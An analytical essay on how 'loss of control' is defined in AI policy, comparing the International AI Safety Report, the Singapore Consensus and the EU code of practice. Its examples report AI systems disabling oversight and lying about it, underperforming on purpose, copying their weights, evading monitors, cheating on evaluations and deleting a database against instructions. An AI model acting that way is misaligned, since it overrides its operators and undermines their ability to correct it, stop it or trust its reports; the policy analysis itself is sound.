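# Loss of control as a policy and governance term for AI risk

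## Where the term comes from and what it presupposes

In AI policy, loss of control is the risk that people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems. Under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, a coding agent that deletes a company's database against instructions may count as a case of it. But the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment to which over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, uses a definition that nothing had met by the report's publication in February 2026.

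*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the code as concerning risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, this covers an agent that ignores an order, because its users could not reliably direct it. Bengio and colleagues keep the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A company that switches off its agent and restores a backup may regain control the same day, in which case the incident would not meet their definition. The difference between the definitions matters in practice because EU rules and a Californian statute now attach duties to the term.

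### From Butler to Russell

The idea that machines might take control is older than the computer. Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country whose people have outlawed machines for fear of what they might become. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), Alan Turing raised the prospect of machines taking control only once, in a piece published after his death, where he cited Butler. His 1951 warning, which Wilks quotes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), is about injury to human pride rather than loss of control. Turing supposed that people might keep thinking machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", but expected that people would still feel "greatly humbled".

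The statistician I. J. Good added the argument from superior intelligence in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, which his argument gives no reason to expect.

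Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), reached a similar worry without assuming that machines would be more intelligent than people. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) began with the problem of speed. He allowed that people may be able to understand any machine they build, but they may not do so until long after it has finished its task, when criticism is useless. Similarly, a driver with working brakes still hits the wall if he reacts too late. Wiener also distinguished the power to stop a machine from the information that one ought to stop it. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, who has sound muscles but falls over because he cannot feel where his limbs are. In his industrial example, a bottle factory set to maximum output bankrupts its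 owner with unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have halted production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it is running had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want.

The dispute over scale is already present in the same paper, where Wiener used the vocabulary of control for both a lost board game and the fate of mankind. He reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, draughts programs could beat the people who had programmed them, and wrote that such programs "escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. A page later he discussed the dominance of the machine, the catastrophe that Butler foresaw.

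Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the worry about losing control of AI its modern form in *Human Compatible: AI and the Problem of Control* (2019). In what he calls the standard model of AI, people fix an objective and the machine pursues it. People can rarely state their objectives completely, and a capable machine with a flawed objective has reason to gather resources and resist interference. Russell proposes a machine that remains uncertain about what people want and so has reason to let them correct it or switch it off.

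*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, cites Russell for the view that control is a threshold. On this view, a sufficiently capable system either stays under human control or does not, and if it does not, the risk is existential. This probably oversimplifies Russell's position, since he has also pointed to social-media algorithms that learn to make their users more predictable, which people can still switch off.

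### How the phrase entered policy

In May 2023 several hundred AI researchers signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) cites the statement as evidence of concern but notes that it does not explicitly refer to loss of control. By autumn 2023 the phrase was in official use. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published days before the November AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, named "misuse, loss of control and societal harms" as examples of the risks from frontier AI that the Summit would address. Frontier AI was the government's term for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. The Summit's declaration referred more loosely to issues of control.

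Grouping loss of control with misuse and societal harm probably shaped the term's meaning. Misuse is harm that a person intends, and societal harm is the combined effect of many ordinary uses. Alongside those two, loss of control most naturally covers harm that begins with the AI system. Bengio and colleagues still classify it this way, under malfunctions with ordinary reliability failures, though they stress that the scenarios they have in mind differ from today's unwanted outputs.

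The severity of a loss of control was less settled at first than it later became. The interim report initiated by the governments at Bletchley called loss-of-control scenarios hypothetical and said that an irreversible loss of control over some systems was "not necessarily catastrophic". Other groups then wrote their own definitions. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by researchers at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, compared these definitions and found their wording too varied to yield a common one. The researchers had found the same lack of agreement in other safety-critical industries, so the problem is not unique to AI.

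### The concepts inside the definitions

A *general-purpose AI model* can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many systems. The same language model may draft letters in an office program, answer customers for an airline and write code for a bank. Each of those products is a system, which combines the model with an interface, tools and limits on what it may do. The EU wording is about losing the ability to direct a model, while the Report's is about systems that operate outside control. The difference matters because one model may be part of thousands of systems, only one of which has gone wrong.

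*Model weights* are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model, so a developer that shuts down its own servers does not stop a copy on someone else's. Bengio and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which a model, given the opportunity, copied what the researchers had presented as its own code and weights to new servers. They add that models could not yet reliably complete the steps needed to self-replicate outside the laboratory, such as passing a cloud provider's identity checks.

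An *AI agent* is an AI system that uses tools to act towards a goal, with little or no supervision of each step. If a chatbot mistakenly suggests a command that would delete a database, an engineer can decline to run it. An agent with access to the database runs the command itself, so the same error may leave no chance for a person to step in.

*Misalignment* is a model's tendency to act against the intentions of its developers, its users or society. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned a goal that fitted its training but not the researchers' purpose. The agent was misaligned, but nobody had lost control of anything that mattered. Whether a model is misaligned also depends on whose intentions are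 considered. For example, a model that writes malware for a criminal does what its user wants even though its developer forbids it.

Definitions and tests also rely on the difference between *capability*, what a model is able to do, and *propensity*, what it tends to do. The two are hard to measure separately in AI. Researchers have told models to reach a goal "at all costs", and the models have disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it. This is good evidence that the models can do this, but much weaker evidence that they would do so under ordinary instructions, since the prompt pushed them towards it. Low scores on capability tests can also reflect propensity rather than a lack of capability. In some experiments, models scored below their usual level after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions on their deployment.

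The last and most extreme concept is *decisive strategic advantage*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2014 as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination", as quoted in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023). That paper sets a stricter condition instead, that the holder must have effective countermeasures against every possible move by its opponents. A program that beats every human at chess has no such advantage, but a system that could defeat every government's attempt to shut it down would be close to having one. According to *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom, he argues that a system that rapidly improves its own intelligence is likely to gain this advantage, and that whatever holds it determines the fate of the world.

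In Bostrom's scheme, a government or an individual human can hold a decisive strategic advantage, as can a machine. A state that came to dominate the world with obedient AI would have such an advantage and full control of its systems. Everyone outside that state would have lost a great deal of control over their own future to other people rather than to AI.

### Five questions for any definition

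The examples so far differ in who loses control, over what, to what degree, for how long and from what cause. A definition that doesn't specify all five will leave some cases undecided.

Official wordings differ on who loses control. The first full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes systems operating outside "anyone's control", while the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities from the same year, refers to "human control". If someone steals a model's weights and runs them, the developer loses control but the thief gains it, so a human still controls the system. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that control is always relative to its holder, and that one event can leave one group in control and another without it.

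Most definitions take the object of control to be the AI system, but Chin and colleagues think this is the wrong object. They argue that people care about getting what they need, and that a farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook will still go hungry. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so people can lose control through disruption alone, even if no AI system gains any. The account's proponents accept that loss of control in this sense has been possible for a long time and needs nothing near superintelligence. A regulator who adopted the definition would therefore have to say which of the many cases were new. Some bodies use the term *oversight* instead of control, which changes the object again, because an engineer may watch every step of a system she cannot stop, or be able to stop a system that nobody is watching.

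On the amount of control lost, an AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* called the term "poorly defined to date" and said that it covers a "very wide spectrum". At the low end, according to the paper, a chatbot that gets round a guardrail is technically a loss-of-control event. The Apollo researchers divide the spectrum into bands. *Deviation* causes harm below the level of national consequences, *bounded* loss of control does severe damage that is difficult but possible to contain, and *strict* loss of control is maximally severe and permanent. The deleted database would be a deviation at most. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* instead adopts the 2026 Report's definition because, on its reading, that definition excludes everything short of catastrophe. This makes sense for people who plan emergency responses, who need to know which events count as emergencies,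 but it is less useful to an engineer who wants to learn from small failures.

How long a loss of control lasts is separate from how severe it is. An agent that blacked out a country's power grid for a day would be a severe but brief case, while a system that copied itself beyond recall and then did very little would be a mild but lasting one. The first full Report required that there be "no clear path to regaining control", and the second requires that regaining it be extremely costly or impossible. The definition in the EU code contains no such condition. Even an irreversible loss need not mean extinction, since *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* lists humanity's complete and indefinite marginalisation among the other possible outcomes.

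Cases of loss of control also differ in their cause. In *active* loss of control, AI systems undermine human control, and the 2025 Report distinguishes systems that someone designed or instructed to do this from systems that do it without such design or instruction. In *passive* loss of control, people hand over decisions to systems too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, which is close to what Wiener feared. The cause can matter a great deal in cases like the deleted database, where the agent may have misread the instruction, pursued a goal that conflicted with it, or obeyed a contrary command that an attacker had hidden in a web page. The same tables would be missing in each case, so the company would need the agent's logs, and perhaps more, to tell which had happened.

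## The definition in the International AI Safety Report

The UK government commissioned the International AI Safety Report after the Bletchley summit, where attending countries asked for a shared scientific assessment of general-purpose AI. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the project and has final responsibility for the text. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl were the lead writers of the second edition, and more than 100 experts contributed. A panel of advisers from countries and international organisations gave only technical feedback, and the writers kept full discretion over the content.

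Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations, and they note that the report does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. A country that nominated a panel member has not thereby agreed to the definition of loss of control. The definition sets the scope of a few pages of research summary and imposes no duties on companies. Imprecise wording does less harm there than in a statute, though the harm may grow when others use the definition in emergency plans, as *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* does.

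### The change of wording between 2025 and 2026

Both editions concern systems outside anyone's control. The 2025 edition also requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control", which depends on whether people can see a way to do so. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues base the test on how difficult regaining control would be, requiring that it be "either extremely costly or impossible".

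Two invented cases show how the 2025 and 2026 wordings differ. In the first, an AI agent has spread copies of itself through the world's largest cloud providers. Engineers know they can remove the copies by shutting down every affected data centre for a week and rebuilding the machines from clean backups. The path to regaining control is clear, so the 2025 wording arguably does not apply. But hospitals and banks would lose their computers for that week, so the case meets the 2026 wording.

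In the second case, an agent hides in one company's network, and for three days nobody knows how to find it. On the fourth day, an engineer stops it by canceling a single password. The 2025 wording arguably applies during the first three days, because the company has no clear path to regaining control. The 2026 wording never applies, because regaining control turns out to be easy.

The new wording therefore includes losses of control that people can reverse only with ruinous harm or expense, and excludes those that are baffling but easy to end. It also changes when people can apply the definition. People in the middle of an incident usually know whether they can see a way out, but they may not know how much harm or expense it will involve until they have taken it. On the second day of the password case, the company's engineers could have said that they saw no way out, but they could only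 have guessed at the harm and expense of ending the incident.

The definition also sets no scale for "extremely costly" and does not specify whose costs count. A week's shutdown could bankrupt a small firm but have little effect on a national economy. It is also unclear whether the damage an agent does before control is regained should count. On the most natural reading it should not, since the clause is about the cost of regaining control. An agent that wrecked even a very expensive factory would then fall outside the definition if it stopped when someone unplugged it.

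### Reading the definition clause by clause

The definition refers to "one or more general-purpose AI systems", so a single system is enough. One escaped agent would count even if thousands of others built on the same model still obeyed their users. The phrase also covers large groups of agents, but it is less clear what it means for a group to be out of control. Suppose a thousand firms each run a trading agent, and together the agents are driving a market into a crash that no single firm can prevent. The definition probably excludes this case, because each firm can still switch off its own agent.

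"Outside of anyone's control" is the strictest clause. It excludes a stolen model that the thief controls, a case that belongs with the misuse risks the Report treats separately.

Partial control is harder to classify. An agent might ignore every instruction but run on rented servers whose owner could cut the power. Bengio and colleagues write that a system would need to be able to prevent "deployers and other actors" from taking countermeasures, which suggests that the server owner's power to stop the agent counts as control. On that reading, the agent remains under control until it can move to machines that its opponents cannot reach, and very few systems that merely disobey would count as out of control.

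The recoverability test sets a minimum for how hard the loss of control is to reverse, but not for how much harm it causes. A program that made copies of itself that no one could remove, and then did nothing, would meet the definition without dominating or injuring anyone. Bengio and colleagues allow for this when they write that the scenarios vary in severity, and that some experts give credence to outcomes as bad as human extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* therefore reads the definition more strictly than the text supports when it says that the definition excludes everything short of catastrophe.

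The text is not entirely consistent about this test either. By the definition, every loss of control is extremely costly or impossible to reverse. But Bengio and colleagues later write that they focus on "particularly severe scenarios" in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. If that focus is narrower than the definition, there must also be milder losses of control that people could reverse more easily, which the definition excludes. The clause probably began as a decision about which cases to cover and ended up in the definition. Anyone who quotes it as the scientific meaning of loss of control may be giving it more weight than intended.

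### Present-day misbehaviour and passive loss

The International AI Safety Report distinguishes its loss-of-control scenarios from the unwanted behaviour of present systems. One of its examples of the latter is an early version of a leading chatbot that sometimes produced threats. One user reported a message that included the words "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you". The chatbot was misaligned in the sense that nobody had intended these outputs, but its makers could still change it or take it offline. Loss of control in the Report's sense would require a system with much greater capabilities that used them in sophisticated ways to undermine oversight. The Report leaves open whether such incidents foreshadow something worse.

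The report makes a second exclusion only in a footnote, which limits the discussion to active loss of control. The footnote attributes passive loss of control to over-reliance on AI and refers readers to a section on human autonomy, which only partly covers similar scenarios. Much of the evidence in that section concerns individuals. In one study, clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after three months of working with it. This is evidence of lost skill in one profession, which is much narrower than a society becoming unable to run its institutions without AI.

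However, the footnote limits only the discussion, not the definition. A system could be "outside of anyone's control" without ever having resisted human control. If people let AI systems manage a country's electricity grid for so long that engineers could take over again only at enormous cost, the case might well meet the definition but fall outside the scope of the section that contains it. Slow losses of this kind therefore have an uncertain place in the Report.

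The Singapore Consensus, which grew out of an international conference on AI safety research in April 2025, covers these cases more clearly. Its definition keeps the older condition that there be no clear path to regaining control, but it also counts control that people cede passively. The electricity grid example would therefore count as a loss of control if nobody could see how to take the grid back, even if every system in it had done exactly what its operators asked. The two documents are otherwise closely related. Bengio sits on the steering committee of the Consensus, and its 2026 edition is meant as a research agenda to complement the Report.

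*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) treats loss of control together with the oversight of automated AI development. AI companies increasingly use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, including in safety evaluations, so their staff may struggle to understand and verify the supervision. A company could therefore lose control of its own safety checks even if no AI system resists it. This example of ceded control is more immediate than the grid because AI companies already work this way.

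### The three conditions

The International AI Safety Report lists three conditions that loss of control would require. AI systems would need *sufficient capabilities* to undermine human control, a *harmful propensity* to use those capabilities in ways that lead to loss of control, and an *enabling deployment environment* where they have or can gain the opportunity to cause harm.

Experts disagree about which capabilities would be sufficient for loss of control. Bengio and colleagues list seven candidates, including deception, persuasion, evading oversight, and the ability to create and maintain copies of oneself. Another is *situational awareness*, the ability of a system to access and use information about itself or its circumstances, such as whether it is being tested. They define all seven by a system's observable outputs and their effects, which avoids any claim about consciousness.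 Deception, for instance, is behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, so a company can test for it without settling whether the system meant to deceive.

The second condition could be met if someone designed or instructed a system to undermine control, but Bengio and colleagues describe misalignment as the more common concern. Misalignment can arise when the goal people give a system doesn't fully capture what they want. In one experiment, AI systems that received feedback on their answers got better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but their answers did not become more accurate. If the reward depends on an evaluator's judgement, a system may learn to influence that judgement instead of doing the task.

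Three factors make a deployment environment more or less dangerous. *Criticality* is the importance of whatever the AI system interacts with, such as an energy grid or a payment network. *Access* covers the resources and channels through which the system can affect the world, including the internet, cloud computing and conversations with people. *Permissions* are its authorisations to take actions, such as running code, opening accounts or making payments. An agent can have access without permission, for example a connection to a bank's payment system but no authority to send money through it.

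A future model might be able to find flaws in software, plan over weeks and hide its activity from monitors. Its training might also have left it with the goal of raising its customer-satisfaction score by any available means, including by disabling whatever might interrupt it. Such a model would meet the first two conditions. If a retailer used it to answer questions about late parcels, it might be able to look up tracking numbers and reply to customers, but not to run code, open accounts or reach its own weights. Criticality would be low, since a wrong answer would cost about as much as a parcel. The model might flatter customers and lie to them about delivery dates, but the retailer would switch it off when the complaints arrived. The third condition would not be met, because the environment would give the model no means of preventing the shutdown.

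If a cloud provider put the same model in charge of its servers, criticality would be high, because thousands of businesses depend on those machines. The model would have access to computing resources and permission to create new servers, so it could copy itself before anyone noticed a problem. Its capabilities and goal would be the same as they were at the retailer. A purchasing decision can therefore change the third condition quickly, even if the person making it knows nothing about the model's goals.

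The parcel example also shows that the third condition is a matter of degree. Bengio and colleagues count personalised conversation as a form of access, and a sufficiently persuasive model might talk a customer into running code for it. The retailer has made the model much less dangerous, but the model's safety still depends partly on how persuasive it is. Bengio and colleagues add that competition pressures companies to cut back on safeguards such as limited access and permissions when these are expensive or slow to develop.

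The three conditions are narrower than the definition because the second, a harmful propensity, applies only to active loss of control. People can also cede control to systems that have no harmful propensity, as in the electricity grid. An assessment based on the three conditions would miss such a case if it found no misaligned system.

### The finding of February 2026 and later evidence

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues found that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. Deception and situational awareness had appeared mainly in tests. OpenAI's o3 model, for example, reasoned during an evaluation about whether to do badly on purpose in order to be deployed. Training had reduced such behaviour but not eliminated it, and penalties sometimes taught models to evade monitoring instead. The ability to survive a shutdown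 was weaker still. On tasks relevant to self-replication, two older models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, did well at obtaining computing power but unevenly at the rest. Loss of control would also require systems to combine these capabilities over long periods in the real world, which Bengio and colleagues judged to be beyond them.

The claim about long periods has become outdated fastest. Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents consistently failed on longer tasks and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles, so long-term autonomous operation was not yet feasible. They estimated that agents could reliably complete tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour. The press release for the International AI Safety Report (2026), however, referred to some software tasks that would take a programmer several hours. The two figures are probably compatible, because an agent that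 succeeds at a long task half the time may be reliable only at much shorter ones.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this figure at 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though a later correction lowered recent values by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. Bengio and colleagues had reported that the task length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A preliminary report by a United Nations scientific panel put the doubling time at four to seven months, according to the journalist Le Poidevin.

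The loss-of-control scenarios require a much longer horizon than 16 hours. The figure is how long the work would take a person, and the agent may finish far sooner or fail half the time. More importantly, nobody in such a test is trying to find the agent and switch it off, whereas a system that had escaped control would have to keep working despite such attempts. METR's results therefore weaken the claim that agents fail at long tasks, but they have little bearing on the claim about survival.

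The claim that the worrying behaviour was largely confined to laboratories also needs revision. In July 2026 Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues described capabilities and behaviour that undermine control as a major practical challenge to safety testing and as early warnings of loss of control. The same month OpenAI disclosed that agents in one of its internal tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The UN panel, as quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, found that the agents had pursued a goal their developers never assigned, cheating on an evaluation, and had gone to extreme lengths to conceal the evidence. The agents evaded oversight and acted on a real company's computers, a combination that the February assessment had placed well beyond the systems of the time.

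The Report does not yet cover this evidence. Two interim updates appeared in late 2025, the second on 25 November according to the Australian Government's *Second key update* (2025), but both came before the second edition, and no further update appears to have followed by early October 2026. An opinion piece by the Report's writers about the first update, quoted in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, had already argued that the field was moving too fast for a single annual report.

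In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) quoted Bengio, the UN panel's co-chair, as saying that all three conditions had come together in a real system that summer. This does not establish that the loss of control described in February had occurred, because people stopped the agents and the panel uses a different definition, which requires only that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The capability condition has also become easier to meet. In February, Bengio and his colleagues required capabilities sufficient to undermine human control, but in September he described the condition as the capability to pursue a misaligned goal. An agent that cheats on a test and is then shut down meets the September condition but may fall far short of the February one.

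## The definition in the EU code of practice

The EU's definition of loss of control comes from a voluntary code of practice, as the AI Act itself does not define the term. The code helps companies whose general-purpose AI models carry *systemic risk* comply with their duties under the Act.

Article 3(65) of the Act sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to *high-impact capabilities*, those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many users or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The impact must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's developer to the businesses that build on the model and their customers.

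None of these conditions mentions control. The link to control comes from recital 110, which lists "unintended issues of control" among the risks that international approaches have identified. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that guide the interpretation of an EU law without creating duties of their own.

The code turns this phrase into a category that companies can assess. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, independent experts drafted the code over nine months and the European Commission released it on 10 July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, describe it as a guide for demonstrating compliance, though following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Because Bengio chaired both one of the code's working groups and the International AI Safety Report, the two definitions probably differ because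 they serve different purposes, not because their writers were unaware of each other's work.

Companies that sign the code list the risks that their model might pose and work out which are systemic. They must also include four systemic risks that the drafters chose: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A company that believes its model is perfectly obedient must still assess the risk of loss of control, though it may conclude that the risk is acceptable.

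### The wording of Appendix 1.4

Appendix 1.4 of the code defines loss of control as the risks that arise from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The word "or" means that losing any one of the three abilities is enough. For example, if a shop can retrain or switch off its customer-service model, but the model keeps granting refunds against instructions, the shop has lost the ability to direct it. If a model follows everyday instructions but responds to retraining by hiding an unwanted behavior instead of dropping it, its developer has lost the ability to modify it.

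A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot shut down the copies on other people's computers. Because the definition includes the ability to shut down a model, read literally it would cover the risks from any such release, even if every copy obeyed its user. The code lists release strategies among the general sources of systemic risk, but its drafters probably didn't mean publication alone to count as loss of control.

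The word "reliably" implies a standard, but the code does not set one. A model that follows 999 instructions out of 1,000 may be reliable enough to draft letters but not to run a power station. It is also unclear whether the word applies only to directing a model or also to modifying it and shutting it down. If it applies to all three, a stop command that fails once in a hundred attempts might count as loss of control, even if a second attempt always works. Companies write their own criteria for accepting a risk and justify them to the EU's AI Office, so in practice they are the first to decide what counts as reliable enough.

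The word "losing" is also awkward, because people can only lose an ability they once had, and nobody has ever been able to make a language model follow every instruction. A strict reader could include a model that recently became erratic but exclude one that had been erratic since its release. This would exempt some of the worst-behaved models, so "losing" probably means little more than "lacking".

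The definition does not require that control be hard to regain. A loss of control that ends after a minute can count, whereas the 2026 Report requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. Elsewhere, the code lists difficulty of reversal as one of six characteristics that contribute to a risk being systemic but are not essential to it. This characteristic concerns lasting changes in the world rather than the difficulty of regaining control. If an agent wiped a hospital's only patient records before someone unplugged it, the change would be hard to reverse even though regaining control of the agent was easy.

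The code's definition is about control of a model, so it can apply even when people keep control of everything else. If AI ran a country's electricity grid and engineers could no longer take over, the definition would arguably not apply as long as people could still direct, modify and shut down each model.

### The sources of the risk

The definition then lists possible sources of loss of control. The broadest is misalignment with human intent or values. Intent and values can conflict, as when an employer tells a model to reject job applicants of a certain religion. A model that complies follows the employer's intent but disregards fundamental rights, which the drafters give as an example of misalignment with values.

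*Self-reasoning* is a model's ability to reason about itself and its surroundings, including whether someone is testing it. This is close to what the Report calls situational awareness. A model that recognises a test could behave well until the test is over, so its developer might wrongly believe that it can direct the model. Deception, also on the list, can create the same false confidence.

Self-replication threatens the ability to shut a model down, since switching off one copy leaves the others running. The code classes a model that copies its own weights out of secure storage as an insider threat, along with disgruntled employees and industrial spies. Resistance to goal modification can make a model harder to modify. Power-seeking can weaken all three abilities, because a model that has gathered money, computing power or permissions may have more ways to avoid interference.

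The remaining sources are self-improvement and the autonomous creation or improvement of other AI. Neither requires the model to resist anyone. If a model improves itself overnight, the developer's safety tests cover only the previous version. A company that lets one model design the next may get a successor that its staff don't understand well enough to correct.

The list mixes capabilities, such as self-replication, with propensities, such as power-seeking. Unlike the 2026 Report, the code does not require both. Companies must consider any of the sources, though finding one does not show that the risk is high.

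The list omits ordinary unreliability, although the code includes it among the propensities that can cause systemic risk in general. This suggests that the drafters were thinking mainly of active loss of control. However, the list is not exhaustive and the definition does not require a particular cause, so a model that ignores instructions because of a simple error could still count.

### How far Article 3(65) narrows the definition

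On its own, the definition could cover an agent that ignores one user's request to stop editing a file. Few people would call this a systemic risk, and there is a good legal argument that the EU rules do not treat it as one. The Act's duties concern only systemic risks, and a voluntary code for meeting those duties cannot enlarge them. Samwald and colleagues also tell companies to interpret Appendix 1, where it leaves doubt, in light of Article 3(65) and the probability and severity of harm. METR (2025) adopted a similar reading in its example of a safety framework that a company might adopt under the code, taking systemic risks to be those that could foreseeably cause large-scale harm.

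The people who led the drafting also favour a narrow scope. In a statement accompanying *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, they wrote that they had assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They urged the Commission to declare that the duties apply only to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. Their request supports the narrow reading, but it also implies that they did not consider the matter settled.

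The wording of the other three risks suggests that loss of control need not meet a threshold of scale or severity. Cyber offence concerns "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", and harmful manipulation must target large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. The entry on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks refers to significant reductions in the barriers to an attack or significant increases in its impact. The drafters included no comparable language in the entry on loss of control. They also designated loss of control as a systemic risk in advance, so a company cannot leave it out of the assessment on the ground that its likely effects are too small.

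These readings conflict less than they seem, because the definition concerns risks *from* losing an ability. The lost ability is the cause, and the risk is the harm that may follow. Article 3(65) limits which harms count, so the agent that ignored one user is not itself a systemic risk, but it may be evidence of one. If thousands of businesses use a model that tends to ignore requests to stop, minor incidents could add up to serious damage across the economy. The Article requires only that the impact can spread, so a company should not wait until it has.

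The condition about high-impact capabilities may exclude more cases than the condition about scale. If a much weaker model would have ignored the same request, the risk is hardly specific to the most advanced capabilities, however many people use the model. The condition is easier to meet if the agent also disables the monitoring software and hides what it did, since weaker models may be unable to. On this view, the code's definition covers many small failures for the purpose of investigation, but only some of them point to a risk that the Act regulates.

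### How the definition changed between drafts

The drafters changed the name and content of the category. The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The second followed in December.

| Version | Name of the risk | What people are unable to do | Kind of AI | Consequence in the definition |
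|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Loss of control | Control it | Powerful autonomous general-purpose models | None |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Loss of human oversight | Oversee and control it | Powerful autonomous general-purpose AI | Possible threats to public safety, or other systemic risks |
| Final code, July 2025 | Loss of control | Reliably direct, modify or shut it down | A general-purpose model with systemic risk | None |

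The first version of the definition was almost circular, since it explained loss of control as an inability to control. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2024) added oversight and a link to harm. They also included in it the automation of AI research, which had been a separate systemic risk. They explain in their notes that capabilities are not risks in themselves, which is probably why they merged the two, but they give no reason for the new name.

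The old name, "loss of control", had probably returned by the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which the chairs published for comment in March. An earlier example framework by METR, based mainly on that draft, lists loss of control among its risks. The chairs described their work on the draft in general terms, as streamlining, clarifying and simplifying the code.

The final version is broader than the second draft in two ways. It no longer requires the AI to be powerful and autonomous, although the code still applies only to the most advanced models, and it no longer mentions public safety. The drafters did not simply move the public safety limit into the rule that companies should interpret the appendix in light of Article 3(65), because both 2024 drafts already contained a similar rule. The history therefore gives some support to the broad reading of the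 definition, although the drafters might have thought the rule made the reference to public safety unnecessary.

The final wording is also easier to test. An evaluator can give a model an instruction, retrain it or try to shut it down, and record whether the attempt succeeded. It is much harder to measure whether people can "oversee" a powerful autonomous AI. This may be why the drafters chose three specific abilities, but they do not confirm it in their published explanations.

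Some critics objected to the choice of risks rather than their wording. In comments on the first draft, Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* warned that effort spent on the chosen categories could leave fewer resources for risks better supported by recent evidence. The drafters later removed large-scale discrimination from the risks that every signatory must assess but kept loss of control.

### Apollo's comparison with the Report

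*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo, 2025) compares the final code with the 2025 edition of the Report. It concludes that AI systems already on the market could plausibly meet the code's definition but not the Report's. It bases this conclusion on two examples, a model that cheats on a test and a coding agent that deletes a company's database. It does not judge which definition is better.

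In the first example, a user gives a model a task, and the model finds a way to score well without doing what the user wanted. Stix and colleagues argue that the user could not reliably direct the model. This fits the wording of the code, but whether the cheating points to a systemic risk depends on the test. If the model cheats on a programming exercise, the user can throw away the bad program. Cheating on a safety evaluation may lead the developer to believe a dangerous model is safe and release it to millions of people. The second case is much closer to Article 3(65), even though the model may have done the same thing in both.

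Neither kind of cheating meets the Report's 2025 definition, because the user can end the session and the developer can withdraw the model, so the model is still under human control. Neither meets the 2026 wording either, because stopping the model would not be impossible or extremely costly. A dangerous model released because of a false score might later escape control, but that would be a separate event.

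The database deletion is a stronger example because it happened outside a test. The agent wiped a business's entire live database after being explicitly told to change nothing. Its users could not reliably direct it, though they could still shut it down. Article 3(65) again makes the case less certain, because the damage fell on one business and the deletion may not have required advanced capabilities. The code's definition also applies to the *model*, and it is unclear how much of the failure was due to the model. Someone gave the agent permission to alter live data, and with read-only access the same model could not have deleted anything. This weakens the example but does not rule it out, because the code requires companies to consider how others may build a model into their software.

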